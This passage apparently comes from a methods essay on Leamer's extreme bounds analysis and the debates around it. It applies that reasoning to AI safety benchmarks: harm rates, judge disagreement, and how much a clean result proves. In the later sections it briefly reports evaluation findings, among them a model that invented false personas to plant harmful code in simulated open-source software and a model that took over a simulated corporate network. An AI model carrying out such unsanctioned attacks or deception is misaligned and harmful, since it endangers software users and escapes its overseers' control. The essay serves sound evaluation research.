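CDF(0) clearly improves on the extreme bounds test for equipment investment and land area, because it separates the two variables with or without weights, while the extreme bounds test treats them alike. But revolutions and coups, significant in fewer than 3 percent of regressions, score 0.995 with weights. Sala-i-Martin explains that in such cases a single regression, or a small group of them, has a much higher likelihood than the rest. Financial development has the opposite problem and passes only without weights. Of the 21 variables above 0.95 with weights, six drop below it in his table without them, although his text mentions only four.

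Sturm and de Haan preferred the unweighted version for this reason. In a later paper, *Determinants of Long-term Growth* (2005), they agreed that the extreme bounds test is too strong and based their conclusions on Sala-i-Martin's approach. Equal weighting is still a choice, however. It counts the regression with all four schooling variables as much as a sensible one, and the result depends on how many near-duplicates of each variable are in the pool.

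### Removing models that fit badly

A more modest change keeps the extreme bounds but limits which regressions can set them. Leamer and Leonard suggested one way to do this in 1983. The regression with all the doubtful variables gives the best-fitting set of coefficients, and the values that fit almost as well form an ellipsoid around that set. The analyst picks a confidence level, often 95 percent, and ignores any estimate outside the corresponding ellipsoid.

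In the schooling example, with a 95 percent ellipsoid for the two doubtful coefficients, the upper bound falls from 8.7 to 6.4, while the lower bound stays at 4.3. The estimate of 8.0 from the regression with no controls is now outside the bounds. With a 99 percent ellipsoid, the upper bound is 6.8. Both levels are conventional, but the claim that a year of school adds less than 6.5 percent to pay holds across the full range only at the 95 percent level.

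Granger and Uhlig (1988), in *Reasonable Extreme Bounds Analysis*, proposed a similar rule based on R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression explains. They kept only the models whose R-squared is close enough to that of the regression with everything in it. This is easy to calculate and to explain, and it deals with the complaint that a hopeless regression can overturn a good one. Somebody still has to decide what "close enough" means, and a looser cutoff can only widen the bounds. The rule also offers no protection against Sala-i-Martin's worry, since a regression that fits well for a bad reason will pass easily. (Benchmark configurations have no comparable measure of fit, so an evaluator can't simply borrow either rule.)

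Both repairs use the full regression as their standard. If the full regression leaves out something important, another regression can come close to it and still be badly wrong.

### Averaging over models of every size

Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller returned to the problem in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth* (2004). They objected that any one regression in an extreme bounds test "carries a veto," however poorly it fits. They proposed a more systematic way of weighting models, a form of Bayesian model averaging in which the analyst gives every model a probability before seeing the data and then updates it according to how well the model fits.

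The 1997 weights had a technical flaw that this method removes. Adding a variable to a regression never makes the fit worse, so weights that reward fit alone favor the largest models. Sala-i-Martin had avoided the problem by giving all his regressions the same number of variables. In the new method, the weight of model *j* is proportional to

*P*ⱼ × *T*^(−*k*ⱼ/2) × *SSE*ⱼ^(−*T*/2)

where *P*ⱼ is the prior probability of the model, *T* is the number of countries, *k*ⱼ is the number of variables in the model and *SSE*ⱼ is the sum of its squared leftovers. The middle term penalizes size. No variable has to be fixed in advance, and the overall uncertainty now includes the spread of estimates between models, which the single-curve version of CDF(0) had left out.

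With 67 variables there are about 1.5 × 10²⁰ possible models, so the three economists drew a random sample of about 89 million. Sampling is safer here than in an extreme bounds test because, as Hlavac points out, a random sample of regressions gives unbiased estimates of an average but tends to miss the most extreme cases, which makes the bounds look too narrow.

Initial income was significant in only 30 percent of the regressions, so it would easily fail an extreme bounds test. But the regressions that estimated its coefficient poorly also fitted the data very poorly, so the method gave them little weight. The final probability that the coefficient is negative, given that initial income belongs in the model, was 99.9 percent. The data raised the probability of belonging in the model for 18 of the 67 variables.

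To set the prior probabilities, they had to choose how many variables they expected a good model to contain. They chose seven, because most growth studies use a moderate number, and conceded that this was "in some sense arbitrary." The choice changes how much an added variable must improve the fit to raise a model's weight. With 88 countries and an expected size of seven, the variable must cut the sum of squared residuals by about 9.5 percent. With an expected size of 28, a cut of about 5.7 percent is enough.

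Sala-i-Martin and his coauthors repeated the analysis with expected model sizes from 5 to 28 variables. Thirteen of the 18 variables kept their support at every size. The other five, including malaria and the number of years an economy had been open to trade, lost support at larger sizes, while three that had looked unimportant gained it. The probability that public investment belongs in the model was 5 percent with an expected size of 7 and 67 percent with 28. Reporting results this way is close to what Leamer had asked for, except that it varies one assumption and he had dozens to vary.

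The new method also gave different results from the old one. An index of economies' degree of capitalism scored 0.987 on CDF(0) in 1997 but now ranked 64th out of 67. Revolutions and coups had scored 0.995 and now had a 3 percent chance of belonging in the model. The change of method doesn't explain all of the difference, because the data also changed, with fewer countries, a few more years of growth and some new variables. Still, a reader who had trusted the 1997 list would have had to drop several of its entries seven years later.

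Some econometricians think averaging is the wrong fix. Ericsson argues that if there is one good model among many bad ones, the usual weights give the bad ones too much influence. If the true model combines variables from several candidates and no single candidate contains them all, averaging gives the true model no weight. Hendry and Krolzig (2004), in *We Ran One Regression*, instead started from a single regression with all the variables and had a computer program remove those that the data did not support. This took only a few minutes, but they had to fill in missing data first, and a program of this kind needs a threshold for deciding which variables to drop.

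## The objection that fragility says little about truth

Hendry and Krolzig rejected extreme bounds analysis rather than trying to repair it. They belonged to a tradition, associated with the London School of Economics, whose members pick one model and test it hard. Economists with similar views had argued since 1985 that Leamer's method measures the wrong thing, because whether a finding is fragile does not determine whether it is true.

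The argument started in 1981, when Thomas Cooley and Stephen LeRoy used extreme bounds analysis to study how much money people choose to hold in cash and bank accounts. Their equation explained these holdings using two interest rates, national output, inflation, credit card transactions and wealth. Textbooks taught that people hold less money when interest rates rise, but Cooley and LeRoy concluded that the data gave this effect little support. McAleer and Pagan (1985), in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, blamed that conclusion on the method. In the published version, McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985) praised Leamer's account of the profession's ills as perceptive and entertaining, but called his remedy "most emphatically not the medicine."

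### What the bounds add to an ordinary F-test

McAleer and Pagan showed that the bounds are functions of the F-statistic for dropping the doubtful variables, and concluded that they are no advance over traditional methods. In the formula given earlier, the distance between the bounds is

√( [ *s*₁² − (*v*₁/*v*₀) × *s*₀² ] × *q* × *F* )

and every symbol in it comes from the standard output of two ordinary regressions.

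The formula also limits when a finding can be fragile. The bracket cannot exceed *s*₁², so the bounds are never more than *s*₁ × √(*qF*) apart. Since the range always includes *b*₁, the estimate from the full regression, it can reach zero only if

*q* × *F* ≥ *t*²

where *t* is *b*₁ divided by its standard error. Suppose that *t* is 5 and there are two doubtful variables. The finding can be fragile only if *F* is at least 12.5, whereas an ordinary test at the 5 percent level rejects dropping two variables once *F* passes about 3. An economist who had run that test would already know that the regression without the doubtful variables was a bad one.

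The objection to the bounds is weaker when there are many doubtful variables. With ten doubtful variables and a *t* of 3, the finding can be fragile at an *F* of 1.5, a value that chance could easily produce. The F-test then gives no reason to keep any of the ten, yet the sign of the focus coefficient may depend on how the economist treats them, which the F-statistic alone would not show.

### Who decides what is doubtful

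McAleer, Pagan and Volker also objected that the bounds come from "highly arbitrary restrictions" on a model's parameters. For instance, a bound might require the effect of credit card transactions to equal minus half the effect of wealth.

Sorting variables into free and doubtful is open to the same complaint. An economist who wants a robust verdict can move a troublesome variable to the free list, and an opponent can classify more variables as doubtful until the range includes zero. McAleer and Pagan wrote that the arbitrariness "exactly parallels" the selective reporting that the method was supposed to replace. Calling a variable doubtful is also a choice about its coefficient, because it means that the economist's best guess is zero. Someone whose best guess was 0.5 would get different bounds from the same list.

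The parallel is close, but "exactly" overstates it. When an economist runs a thousand regressions and reports one, readers can't see the other 999, but they can see and dispute a published list of doubtful variables. The capital punishment example presents its five sets of beliefs openly, so readers can see how they differ.

Leamer replied that economists already study fragility whenever a result matters enough, but they do it badly. When Isaac Ehrlich claimed in 1975 to have shown that executions deter murder, one critic changed the variables, another changed the observations and a third changed the treatment of cause and effect. Readers had to piece the results together. Leamer wanted each study to test the fragility of its own results in an organized way.

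Leamer also criticized the alternative proposed by McAleer, Pagan and Volker, which was to start from a general model, simplify it and evaluate the result rigorously. He saw this as one improvised route through many possible models. A researcher could set dozens of coefficients to zero because they missed an arbitrary significance level, then run tests on the simplified model that sometimes outnumbered the observations. Leamer doubted that anyone knew which inferences were legitimate after that process.

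Cooley and LeRoy (1986) defended their study in a reply. Their original paper had already met the objection about implausible estimates, since according to Ericsson it kept the bounds within a likelihood ellipsoid. But a reader who would have sorted the variables differently still has no reason to accept the verdict.

### Testing the method on accepted theories

Ehrlich later joined the dispute with Liu in *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*. They applied extreme bounds analysis to well-known models of demand, production and investment in human capital (the skills people acquire through education and training). They reported that basic economic theory would count as fragile if tested the way Leamer had tested the evidence on capital punishment. The law of demand, which holds that people buy less of something as its price rises, could fail the test.

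They attributed the failure to the method's neglect of theory. If theory requires income in a demand equation, a regression without income is a mistake, and its estimate should not affect the verdict. Ehrlich and Liu used theory to guide a sensitivity analysis of murder and other crimes across American states in 1940 and 1950, and they found support for deterrence.

A defender of Leamer could accept the result about demand. "Fragile" describes what one data set can show, and economists believe in the law of demand because of much other evidence. But then a fragile verdict is not a reason to doubt the proposition itself, though most readers would take it as one. The appeal to theory is also limited, because it works best where nobody disputes the theory. The two sides disagreed about whether murderers respond to incentives, and Ehrlich had his own result to defend.

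### Robust or fragile, with or without the true model

Ericsson put the objection in its most general form. He asked whether a result's robustness depends on the set of regressions including the true model, the process that generated the data. He answered with four propositions, which together state that a result can be robust or fragile whether or not the set includes the true model, and gave a small example of each. In all four examples, the focus variable has a true coefficient of 1, there is one doubtful variable, and the economist runs one regression with it and one without.

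| Example | True model in the set? | Estimates with and without the doubtful variable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The doubtful variable has no effect | Yes | 1.0 and 1.0 | Robust |
| 2. As in 1, but both regressions omit a variable that matters | No | 1.0 and 1.0 (both wrong if the omitted variable is correlated with the focus variable) | Robust |
| 3. The doubtful variable matters and is correlated with the focus variable | Yes | 1.0 and −0.5 | Fragile |
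| 4. As in 3, but both regressions omit a variable that matters | No | 1.0 and −0.5 | Fragile |

His third example is easier to follow with a story attached. Suppose that test scores depend on tutoring and on how difficult a student finds the subject:

score = 1 × tutoring − 3 × difficulty + leftover

Tutoring, difficulty and the leftover all have a variance of 1. Students who struggle get more tutoring, so tutoring and difficulty have a correlation of 0.5. An economist with data on 100 students wrongly believes that difficulty has no effect on scores and lists it as a doubtful variable.

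With difficulty in the regression, the estimate for tutoring is close to 1. Its standard error is √(1 / (100 × 0.75)), or about 0.12, which gives a *t*-ratio above eight. Without difficulty, the estimate is about

1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5

because tutoring now takes the blame for the troubles of the students who receive it. The bounds are therefore −0.5 and 1.0, and the finding is fragile.

Yet the correct regression, which includes difficulty, measured the effect of tutoring very precisely, and the data strongly favor it. It explains about 88 percent of the variation in scores, compared with about 3 percent for the regression without difficulty. The F-statistic for dropping difficulty is around 675, where 4 would be enough to reject leaving it out. Using the likelihood ellipsoid would exclude the worse regression, and the finding would then count as robust. But someone who read only the original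 method's result would conclude that the study had shown nothing about tutoring.

A true model therefore need not be robust to changes in its variables. If a control matters, removing it ought to change the answer. Kuorikoski and colleagues, who defend a different kind of robustness analysis, agree.

Ericsson's second example is more worrying. The doubtful variable has no effect, so including it or leaving it out makes no difference. A third variable does have an effect, with a coefficient of 1, but neither regression contains it. As long as it is uncorrelated with the focus variable, both estimates are right on average. Give the two a correlation of 0.5, and both estimates become

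1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

With 100 observations the standard error is about 0.13, so the true value of 1 lies well outside the usual margin of error. The bounds almost coincide, and a reader couldn't tell from them that both regressions are off by half.

The error can also reverse the sign. Suppose the school in the tutoring story never recorded difficulty, and the economist's only doubtful variable is the students' height, which affects neither scores nor tutoring. The regressions with and without height now both give about −0.5. With 1,000 students the standard error is about 0.09, so the conclusion that tutoring lowers scores is robust and highly significant, but false. The same can happen in a safety benchmark if every judge prompt runs on a judge model that misses harmful content in a certain language. All the configurations will then give similar harmful-response rates that are too low.

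Ericsson also produced the four cases with real data, again using the demand for money. He treated an equation that he and Hendry had fitted to 100 quarters of British data, from 1964 to 1989, as the true model because it had held up under many tests by other researchers. He then removed variables from it. The interest rate was robust whether or not the full equation was in the set. A term for the recent change in money holdings relative to prices and spending was fragile in both cases, although it was significant at the 0.3 percent level in the full equation. In one comparison, leaving out the interest rate reversed that term's sign. Ericsson concluded that Leamer's measure of robustness was "useless in practice," which seems too harsh given how well the ellipsoid works in his own third example.

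### Explaining why models disagree

Ericsson wanted economists to ask a different question when two models disagree. A model encompasses a rival if someone who accepts it can work out why the rival gets the results it does. The formula for omitted-variable bias is the simplest tool for this. Anyone who accepts the full tutoring regression can predict that the one without difficulty will give −0.5, and it does. The reverse fails: an economist who accepts the short regression has to predict that adding difficulty will leave the tutoring estimate at −0.5, and it jumps to 1. The disagreement that made the finding fragile is now evidence for the full model. (An evaluator can put the same question to two judges that disagree about a benchmark.)

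Ericsson extended the idea to other kinds of information. A good model's residuals should look like pure noise, and its coefficients should stay the same in other periods and after a change of policy. The British money equation passed the policy-change test, since its coefficients remained stable through changes that disrupted simpler equations for inflation and the interest rate.

Encompassing cannot expose an error that all the models share. In the second example, an economist who accepts either regression can predict the other's result perfectly, even though both regressions are biased. Ericsson acknowledges that no procedure protects against variables missing from the most general model, and he advises making that model general enough at the start.

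Hendry and Krolzig built their program around this approach. It deletes variables that fail a significance test and checks that the remaining model still passes the other tests and encompasses the model it came from. They also answered the objection that such a search will inevitably find flukes. If 41 irrelevant variables are each tested at the 2.5 percent level, about one will pass by chance. In data on 72 countries, their program kept 16 of 41 variables, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

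A second data set, with 138 countries and 62 candidate variables, produced a model with only five variables. Only equipment investment and the Confucian share of the population appear in both models. Equipment investment had failed Sala-i-Martin's extreme bounds test because of a few regressions, so the program's result is probably better on this point. But *We Ran One Regression* does not claim that either model is true. Its argument requires the true model to be a special case of the general model it starts from, an assumption that Hendry and Krolzig found "hard to believe here."

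Simulations can show which method does better when that assumption holds. Hoover and Perez (2004), in *Truth and Robustness in Cross‐country Growth Regressions*, took 36 real variables for 107 countries and generated artificial growth rates from a known selection of 0, 3, 7 or 14 of them. They tested how well three methods recovered the selection, using 12,000 artificial data sets in total. Hoover (2012) describes the results in *The Role of Hypothesis Testing in the Molding of Econometric Models*. Levine and Renelt's version of extreme bounds analysis almost never accepted a false variable, but it "rejects almost every regressor true or false," and its ability to detect true variables fell nearly to zero when there were many of them. A version of Sala-i-Martin's test accepted too many false variables. The third method, a general-to-specific search, included false variables no more often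 than its significance level allowed and found true variables almost as often as someone who knew the right model in advance.

The comparison somewhat favors the winning method, which Hoover and Perez had helped to develop. The true variables were always among the 36 candidates, a condition that Hendry and Krolzig doubted would hold in practice. Leamer also never offered the bounds as a way to identify true variables. Even so, the simulations count against the common reading of "fragile" as "probably not real." If growth had 14 true causes, the bounds would have labeled nearly all of them fragile.

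### Better designs instead of more regressions

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke offered another solution in 2010. They agreed with Leamer that the econometrics of the early 1980s deserved little trust. According to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer’s EconTalk Interview*, they credited later improvements mainly to research design and much less to sensitivity analysis. Economists had learned to use randomness, by running experiments or finding situations where something close to chance decided who received a treatment.

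In the tutoring example, if the school assigns tutoring by lottery, tutoring and difficulty are uncorrelated, so the estimate without difficulty becomes 1 + 0 × (−3) = 1. The finding is no longer fragile, and it no longer matters whether the school recorded difficulty. Neither bounds nor encompassing can make that record unnecessary.

When there is no lottery, economists often look for an instrumental variable, something that affects who gets the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The distance from a student's home to the tutoring center might be one. An economist who uses it has fewer controls to argue about, but has to defend the claim that distance affects scores only through tutoring. That claim is false if the families who care most about school choose to live nearby. The argument is still shorter and easier to check, because it rests on one assumption instead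 of a long list.

Leamer granted in his written response that experiments, deliberate or accidental, can be extremely helpful, but he thought Angrist and Pischke overstated the benefits. He also discussed the limits of asymptotic results, which hold exactly only as the sample size approaches infinity. In an interview he stressed that an estimate from one setting may not apply in another. A lottery at one school measures the effect of tutoring on the students who entered it, and a different school may have other tutors and students. The Incidental Economist replies that this is true of every study and is a separate matter from robustness. That seems right for extreme bounds in the narrow sense, where the data stay fixed and only the variables change. Leamer also repeated his 1983 complaint that a typical paper prints only one of the many models its author probably estimated.

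### What a verdict can still tell a reader

None of these critics showed that the bounds are inaccurate as a description. The tutoring estimate does depend on controlling for difficulty, and a reader who rejects that control needs to know it. But the bounds cannot show that a robust finding is true or that a fragile one is unsupported. A robust finding may be false if all the regressions share an error, and a fragile one may still be supported if there is no good reason to trust the regression that contradicts it.

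How much this objection weakens the test for a benchmark depends on what varies. In *Some varieties of robustness*, Woodward (2006) warns against applying arguments about one kind of robustness to another. A model that omits a needed control gives a wrong estimate for a known reason, so its disagreement with a better model need not count against the better one. Two judges who read the same response are more like two thermometers in the same room. If one labels it harmful and the other safe, either one is mistaken or they define harm differently, and the evaluator has to find out which. Their agreement is good evidence only to the extent that they would not make the same mistake.

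## Stating the finding so that it can be tested

An evaluator has to know exactly what a finding claims before testing it, and published findings often combine several claims. One example is *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity test in which a language model simulated every other system, and checked whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets without permission. In some runs, the model invented false personas and used them to slip harmful code into open-source software that existed only in the simulation.

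The title is an existence claim, so one confirmed attack is enough to establish it. The subtitle adds a comparison, that the model attacks "more frequently than previous OpenAI models." This could be false even if every recorded attack were genuine, because a different scenario might lead the older models to attack more often. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported the result as a level, which would probably change with almost any change to the setup.

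### From a headline to a number

A testable claim needs a focus quantity, the single number that determines whether the claim is true, and a reversal value, the value of that number at which the claim stops being true. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template for the focus quantity: the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For a harmful-response rate, the amount is a share, the concept is harm under some written definition, the population is the requests that the benchmark represents, and an instance is one response.

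Evaluators can easily leave it unclear whether an instance is a prompt or a response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful output for four of 328 prompts, or 1.2 percent. But Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 percent. A claim that the rate is "below 1 percent" would be false for prompts but could be true for responses, which are what users receive.

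The kinds of claim differ in what the extreme bounds have to exclude:

| Claim | Focus quantity | Reversal value | The claim holds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: "the harmful-response rate is below 5 percent" | The rate | 5% | The highest value is below 5% |
| Comparison: "A is safer than B" | B's rate minus A's | 0 | The lowest value is above 0 |
| Ranking: "A is safer than B, and B than C" | The smaller of the gaps A to B and B to C | 0 | The lowest value is above 0 |
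| Effect: "the new system prompt reduces harm" | Rate before minus rate after | 0 | The lowest value is above 0 |
| No effect: "the scaffold makes no difference" | Rate with minus rate without | A stated margin, such as 2 points either way | Both bounds are inside the margin |
| Existence: "the model can be made to do X" | Rate of X | 0 | The highest value is above 0 |
| Absence: "the model does not do X" | Rate of X | A stated small rate | The highest value, with its sampling error, is below that rate |

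### Comparisons, rankings and changes

For a comparison, the evaluator should take the difference within each configuration and then find the extremes. Comparing the two models' separate ranges can hide a consistent difference. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, had three models each hold 120 conversations with a simulated user, and then had the same three models judge all the conversations for deception. The table gives the share of conversations that each judge found free of it:

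| Judge | GPT-5.5 tested | Opus-4.7 tested | Grok-4.3 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus-4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok-4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

Opus-4.7 ranges from 64 to 99 percent and Grok-4.3 from 50 to 97, so the ranges mostly overlap, but Opus-4.7 is ahead under every judge, by 14, 30 and 2 points. The bounds on the difference are 2 and 30, so the comparison is robust across these judges, although a gap of 2 points is well within sampling error. GPT-5.5 leads Opus-4.7 by 18 points under one judge and trails it by 17 under another, so that comparison is fragile, and no ranking of all three models holds under every judge.

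*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. Each row of this table applies one procedure to all three models, which is the usual reason to trust a comparison, but GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 each rank first when they are the judge.

Claims about the effect of a change depend heavily on the reversal value. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 points. With more than 60,000 scored responses, that drop is significantly different from zero, but it is smaller than the 2-point margin within which Gringras had declared in advance that results would count as equivalent. It is therefore correct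 to say either that ReAct lowers measured safety or that it makes no difference that matters, depending on whether the drop is compared with zero or with the 2-point margin.

A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered safety scores by 7.3 points on average. On questions that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The claim that the scaffold lowers safety could therefore still hold for the average model, but not for every model.

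### Why one success is enough for an existence claim

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems. This claims only that some configuration succeeds, so the seven failed attempts do not weaken the conclusion, and neither would a hundred failures with a worse prompt.

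Only the highest success rate matters for an existence claim, so Leamer's rule would give the wrong verdict here. If the rate ranges from 0 percent in one configuration to 30 percent in another, the finding would count as fragile under the rule because the range includes zero. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) similarly recommends treating capability test results as lower bounds, since a better prompt or scaffold might reveal greater capability.

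The same model failed on a second range, a simulated industrial site called Cooling Tower. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the office network before reaching them. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. That doesn't prove that the April version could have done it, but it shows how quickly a claim that a model cannot do something can go out of date.

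But the one success has to be valid. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of safe responses, a benchmark of 520 prompts will produce about five apparent failures from a model that never misbehaves, and every further configuration adds more. Somebody should therefore read the response and reproduce it. Claims about motives need more evidence, because one transcript can prove that a model wrote a false statement but not that it was pursuing a hidden goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which relied too much on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals.

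### What a clean result can establish

A claim that a model lacks a capability or behavior is harder to support, because one valid counterexample refutes it and a test that finds nothing still leaves other prompts and configurations untried. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that a model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

Kaur calculated how much a clean result is worth. Suppose that a harm rate of *p* would be unacceptable and half that rate would be acceptable. If a benchmark of *n* independent prompts produces no harmful responses, the odds that the model is unacceptable are multiplied by

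[ (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2) ]ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*/2)

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If *p* is 1 percent, a clean run multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by 0.07, so someone who started at 50 percent should now put the chance at about 7 percent. If *p* is 0.1 percent, the factor is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 43 percent. Rare harms seldom show up in 520 prompts even when the model is unacceptable, so a clean run is weak evidence that they won't occur.

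The number of clean prompts an evaluator needs follows from the same formula:

| Unacceptable rate | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The last column suits a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Kaur defines a result's evidential ceiling as the most it can move the odds on a given budget. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean benchmark cannot halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

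A run with no harmful responses still puts an upper limit on the harm rate. At 95 percent confidence the limit for *n* prompts is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for 520 prompts is 0.57 percent, or about one response in 174. The limit never reaches zero, so a researcher who claims that a harm is absent has to name a small rate that the claim rules out. A single harmful response in 520 refutes "the model never does this," but it also divides the odds that the rate is 1 percent rather than 0.5 percent by about 7. A model with a rate of 1 percent would produce about five harmful responses on average.

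The calculation assumes that prompts are independent, but many benchmark prompts paraphrase one another. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they carry roughly as much information as 274 independent prompts.

Kaur stresses that a harm rate applies to a specific configuration of model, attack method, scoring rule and sampling settings. For example, a judge that misses every harmful response will give any model a harm rate of zero. A claim that harm is absent therefore needs support in every admissible configuration, and the claim depends on the configuration with the highest upper limit on the harm rate.

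The value of a clean result also depends on how well the test distinguishes acceptable models from unacceptable ones. Kaur gives the example of a team of attackers that elicits harm from 90 percent of unacceptable models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is unacceptable fall by a factor of 9. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1 percent. If the team also succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, five clean campaigns would reduce the odds by a factor of only 7.6. Developers can estimate the 90 percent figure by trying the attack on a model that they know has the capability, but Kaur found that they almost never report it.

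### Defining and incidental choices

The wording of a finding determines the configurations in which it must hold. A choice is defining if changing it would produce a different claim. All other choices are incidental, and the evaluator has to vary them.

The same choice can be defining for one claim and incidental for another. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on a particular model and scaffold, and claims that the assistant gives harmful answers less than 5 percent of the time. The scaffold is defining, because the assistant would be a different product with another one. If the company makes the same claim about the model in general, the scaffold is incidental, because customers will build their own scaffolds and the rate has to stay below 5 percent in all the reasonable ones. Gringras's results for Opus 4.6 show how much this distinction can matter.

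Safeguards work the same way. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and notes that the results do not reflect public deployment. The model version is nearly always defining, yet people still confuse versions. Epoch AI, a research group, found that part of a dispute over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at hacking arose because some benchmarks had used an early, weaker version.

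A judge's prompt contains both kinds of choice. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, treats the order of the instructions as incidental but regards a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument. In Kishore's simulated data, narrowing the claim also raises reliability. Ratings averaged over three models and four prompts have a reliability of 0.93 if the three models stand for any capable model, and 0.98 if the claim concerns only those three.

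Defining choices resemble the free variables in a regression, and incidental choices resemble the doubtful ones. But an economist calls a variable doubtful because of a belief about the world, so economists who disagree can still test the same claim with different lists of doubtful variables, whereas evaluators who disagree about which choices are defining are testing different claims. The evaluators can often resolve their disagreement by rewording one of the claims. An economist can also leave out a doubtful variable, but an evaluator can't run a benchmark without a judge or sampling settings, so no configuration can serve as a standard the way the full regression does.

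McAleer and Pagan complain that analysts can get the verdict they want by reclassifying variables. Requiring the headline to name the defining settings partly answers this complaint. A developer whose finding fails under other scaffolds can still classify the scaffold as defining, but must then add "in our scaffold" to the headline. This makes the finding robust by narrowing it, and readers can see the narrower claim in the headline.

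### Broader claims need more evidence

Each choice reclassified from defining to incidental adds configurations to the set, so the bounds can widen but not narrow. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measures. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer such questions, weaker evidence that it can answer science questions in other formats, and much weaker evidence of general reasoning.

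A criterion is something a test can measure directly, while a construct is abstract. For example, "refuses the requests in this benchmark" is a criterion and "is harmless" is a construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78 percent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including definitions of harmlessness. Only 53 percent of the benchmark papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to define the phenomenon precisely and to say what the definition leaves out.

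Extreme bounds can test whether a claim extends to more judges or scaffolds, but not whether a model that refuses certain requests is harmless, because every configuration in the set measures refusals. Kishore built a hidden preference for longer answers into simulated ratings, and neither high reliability nor good agreement with human raters revealed it.

### Rewriting a headline

When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model "more robustly refuses requests for disallowed cyber assistance." The evidence was its own set of jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused far more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. A testable version might read:

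*On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak requests, the released version of GPT-6 Astra refuses a share of requests at least 10 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol does, under one written definition of refusal, for every admissible judge model, judge-prompt wording, system prompt and sampling setting.*

The focus quantity is Astra's refusal rate minus Sol's in the same configuration, which was 32.5 points in OpenAI's test. The reversal value is 10 points, a margin chosen here for illustration. If Astra refused 85 percent of requests and Sol 80 percent in even one admissible configuration, the claim would be false, because Astra would lead by only 5 points. The models, the requests and the definition of refusal are defining, and everything after "for every" is incidental. Anyone who takes "robustly" to cover jailbreaks that OpenAI did not test would have to treat the requests as incidental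 too, and run both models on requests from other sources.

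## Justifying the set of admissible configurations

The rewritten claim about GPT-6 Astra has to hold in every admissible configuration, so nobody can assess it without knowing which ones are admissible. The evaluator can't test every possible configuration, because someone can always write another judge prompt. Leamer faced the same difficulty in regression and called it the horizon problem.

### A list without an end

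In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer asks why an economist who controls for the light on a plot of land should not also control for rainfall, then temperature, soil depth, soil grade and so on without end. The economist has to stop somewhere, and Leamer concedes that the exact point "must be whimsical." He expects this to do little harm, because on a long enough list it should hardly matter whether the last variable is soil depth or soil grade. But he also warns that there is no formal way to know what "inferential monsters" lurk beyond the end of the list.

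For one kind of choice in a benchmark, his expectation is reasonable. Suppose that an evaluator picks judge-prompt wordings at random from a large supply of paraphrases of the same instructions. The next wording is no more likely than any earlier one to give the highest rate, or the lowest. The chance that it falls outside the range of the first *n* is therefore

2 / (*n* + 1)

which is 40 percent after four wordings, 10 percent after 19 and 2 percent after 99. Bounds from four wordings are probably too narrow, but after 99 the evaluator can add another or leave it out with little risk of changing the result.

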